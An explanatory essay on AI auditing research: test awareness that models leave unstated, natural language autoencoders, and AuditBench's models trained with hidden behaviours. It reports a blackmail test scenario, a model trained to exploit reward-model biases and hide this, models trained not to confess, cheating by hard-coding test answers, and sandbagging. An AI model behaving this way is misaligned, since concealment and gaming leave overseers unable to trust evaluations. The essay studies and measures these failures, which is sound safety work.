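Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. The two measures may not be comparable, because a model could identify a test when asked without having thought about it earlier. Still, a search of the written reasoning alone could miss many cases where a model recognises a test.

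### Turning activations into sentences

When Anthropic audited Opus 4.6 before its release, it used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the tool, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations for one token and writes a short text about them. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to recover the original activations.

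If $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ is the text and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2$$

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained. This compares the average error with the error from guessing the average activation $\bar h$ every time:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

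If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the fraction explained is 0.7. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another model, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier style. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

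Unlike an SAE, an NLA has no fixed dictionary, so it can describe a concept for which an SAE has no feature. It can also describe things that aren't there. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true.

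### Awareness that Opus 4.6 did not mention

One of Anthropic's tests puts the model in a simulated company where an engineer plans to shut it down. The model learns that the engineer is having an affair, and the test measures whether it will blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

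To measure this more systematically, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one explanation referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

They applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. On ten of them, more than 5% of transcripts counted as showing awareness of a test, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The model stated its awareness in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

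Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make a model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the measure rose or fell accordingly.

- **Real use.** Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, the measure flagged only two, both conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** They added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they sampled, measured awareness rose in the first case and fell in the second.
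- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a request from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although some of the differences were within the noise.

These checks make it hard to dismiss the explanations as random inventions, but the verbalizer may be adding its own inferences. It is a capable language model, and it may infer from activations about an exam-style question that the question comes from a test, even if the original model had not. That would also produce higher scores on evaluations than on realistic prompts. The steering result shows that the NLA can detect the concept once someone has added it, but doesn't show that the concept was there beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could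 infer too much, but think that giving it only one activation at a time limits this.

Some of the measured awareness may also have little to do with safety. One explanation that counted as aware mentioned the "swebench task format". A model can recognise a familiar type of programming problem without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty.

The percentages are rough. The researchers treated the 4% from Claude Code as an approximate noise level, but a result of two transcripts out of 50 is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 14%. The share of transcripts that count as aware also depends on how many tokens are checked, and checking 100 instead of 50 could only increase it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

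### Causes that nobody had listed

Evaluators already suspected evaluation awareness, so the audit mainly showed how often it went unstated. Another finding from the same audit is closer to the discovery of an unknown factor. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any obvious hint of it. The word "vodka" appeared later in the prompt, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

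The model seemed to persistently treat Russian as the user's real first language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and then found such examples. Few people would include "subtle signs of a foreign first language" in a scenario grid. But ordinary testing had already exposed this failure, and the internals helped explain it.

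A further experiment tested whether a concept in the explanations affected behaviour. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. An evaluator needs this kind of evidence to tell a cue that changes behaviour from one the model only represents. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

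### How often recent models consider that they may be in a test

Few tests of the latest models lack the cue. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure does not measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief.

Anthropic's figure for the same model comes closer to measuring influence. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes it from the system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice.

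| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This omission is serious because, if awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, the failure rate in real use could be close to the audit's low rate or far above it.

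*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, also saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

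### An auditing game with a known answer

Researchers can't tell what an audit of an ordinary model missed, so they train models to have a hidden behaviour and ask investigators to find it. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses models trained to believe that they should add type hints, which are optional annotations, to Python code during evaluations. If a model adds more type hints than usual but its reasoning never mentions a test, the type hints show that it was aware of the evaluation without saying so. Researchers can then check a method that reads the model's internals against the type hints in its code.

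Anthropic ran a larger exercise in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of these graders, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this.

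Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Because they had both the internals and the data, comparing them with the fourth team can't show how much each kind of access helped.

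Later experiments suggest that the SAE's training data mattered most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE may have served as an elaborate search engine for incriminating documents. Evaluators looking for unknown cues can't assume that the SAE's training data describes them.

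Researchers trained both an SAE and an NLA on generic text and gave them to a new agent. The SAE did not reliably help, because it had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. With the NLA, the agent could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data. It typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models.

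This is the best evidence in the study that internals can reveal a cause that is absent from both the prompts and the tool's own training texts. The NLA had an advantage, though, because it started as a copy of the altered model and so had absorbed the documents indirectly. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from internals, which is reasonable but probably raised the NLA's score.

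The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. It helped them explain behaviour they had already seen more than it helped them find new behaviour. Finding new behaviour matters more for coverage, and the list of planted biases makes it measurable. For example, an agent that finds 12 of the 47 has found 26% of them, a percentage that no audit of an ordinary model can provide.

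### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

A test with only one planted objective may favour one tool by luck. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

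Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It could chat with the model and, in most setups, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

White-box tools read or change a model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. The table shows some of the results across all 56 models.

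| Additional tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a standard list of 106 scenarios | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings forced on the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's turn | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |

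For the three tools in the last three rows, a second language model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator had to write them itself, these tools were no better than chat alone.

The five white-box tools helped on one group of models, those trained on documents and with the weaker method of preventing confessions. On that group, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with the stronger method, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provided little benefit on any group as a whole.

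An SAE did help in one case. A model trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the black-box tools with varied inputs, however, led to success in 15 runs. The model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the tools may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

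With the standard list of scenarios, the investigator discovered in 41 of 64 runs that some models defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. But the list reduced discoveries of excessive concern for animal welfare from 60 runs to 37. Many of the scenarios gave the model an opportunity for serious sabotage, and investigators who read the transcripts spent their effort on hypotheses from the list, so a scenario list can draw attention away from behaviors it does not cover.

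### The prompts limit what internals can show

The most instructive failure for coverage involved a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An ordinary grid of scenarios would probably omit the user's employer. None of the white-box tools helped find the behaviour. The tool that made the model write the user's turn exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

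Sheshadri and colleagues ran their SAE on 50 generic prompts. If none of these came from someone at Anthropic, the relevant features were unlikely to fire. Even with access to a model's internals, an evaluator who reads only the features active on a narrow set of prompts will miss features that other prompts would activate.

Part of the black-box tools' advantage may come from the variety of their inputs rather than from ignoring the internals. The best black-box tools ran many varied inputs through the model, and the limit of 25,000 tokens did not count the tools' output. The SAE had a fixed set of generic prompts. Recording SAE features on the varied inputs would be a fairer test.

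The investigator was also a fairly small model, and it sometimes failed to use good evidence. The SAE found features for competitive programming in a model that cheats at programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of tools.

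White-box access may still be needed elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves traces in a small part of a model's activations.

### From a discovered cue to a coverage figure

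When an audit discovers a cue, evaluators have one more thing to vary, but they still don't know what share of such cues the suite covers. They can use the discovery in two-sided coverage only if they apply that measure more strictly than its basic rule requires.

Suppose the evaluator of the office assistant runs 200 tests over the 12 cells. In 192 of them (96%), the model represents that it may be in a test, and in the other eight this cue is absent. The basic rule counts the cue as covered both when present and when absent. If the rule requires both in every cell, there are 24 units to cover, and the eight runs can fill at most eight of the 12 "absent" ones. Coverage is then at most 20 of 24, or 83%, and the evaluator can see which cells still need a run without the cue.

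Even those eight runs might miss the failure. If the model deletes records on only 10% of unsuspecting attempts in three of the 12 cells, and never in the other nine, eight runs spread at random over the cells would show no failure about 82% of the time. The evaluator needs a minimum number of runs on each side, not just one.

Errors in detecting the cue cause a bigger problem. On Anthropic's blackmail test, the NLA measure detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in its own words, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. If a detector missed a quarter of the 192 suspicious runs, it would add 48 runs to the eight that really lack the cue. About 86% of the runs labeled "absent" would then be mislabeled, and coverage would look far better than it is. An evaluator should count the cue as absent only when neither the model's text nor its internals show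 it, and should first measure the detector's errors on models such as those that add type hints.

Sorting runs by awareness also doesn't show that awareness changes the behaviour. The eight runs in which the model suspected nothing may involve easier tasks. Evaluators could test this better by running an artificial and a realistic version of the same situation, checking that awareness differs between them, and comparing how often the model deletes records in each.

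All of this covers a single cue. To compute a percentage over many cues, the evaluator needs to fix a list of them before looking at the suite. The evaluator could build this list by running an NLA on a sample of ordinary conversations and grouping the explanations into recurring themes. Coverage would then be the share of themes that are present in some of the suite's scenarios and absent from others. Explaining 50 tokens from each of 1,000 conversations, at about 500 tokens per explanation, would require generating about 25 million tokens. That seems affordable for a developer, but a sample of that size could easily miss a rare cue. An SAE takes less compute to run, so it could cover a larger sample, but its dictionary has the faults described in the previous section.

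Researchers could use AuditBench to test whether such a list finds anything. They could take the model that favours Anthropic's staff and start with a suite in which nobody mentions an employer. They would check whether "works at Anthropic" appears among the missing units and how many entries rank above it. They would then write tests for the top entries and compare the failures with those from an equal number of varied prompts written without access to the internals. This would be a demanding comparison, since black-box tools already found that behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.
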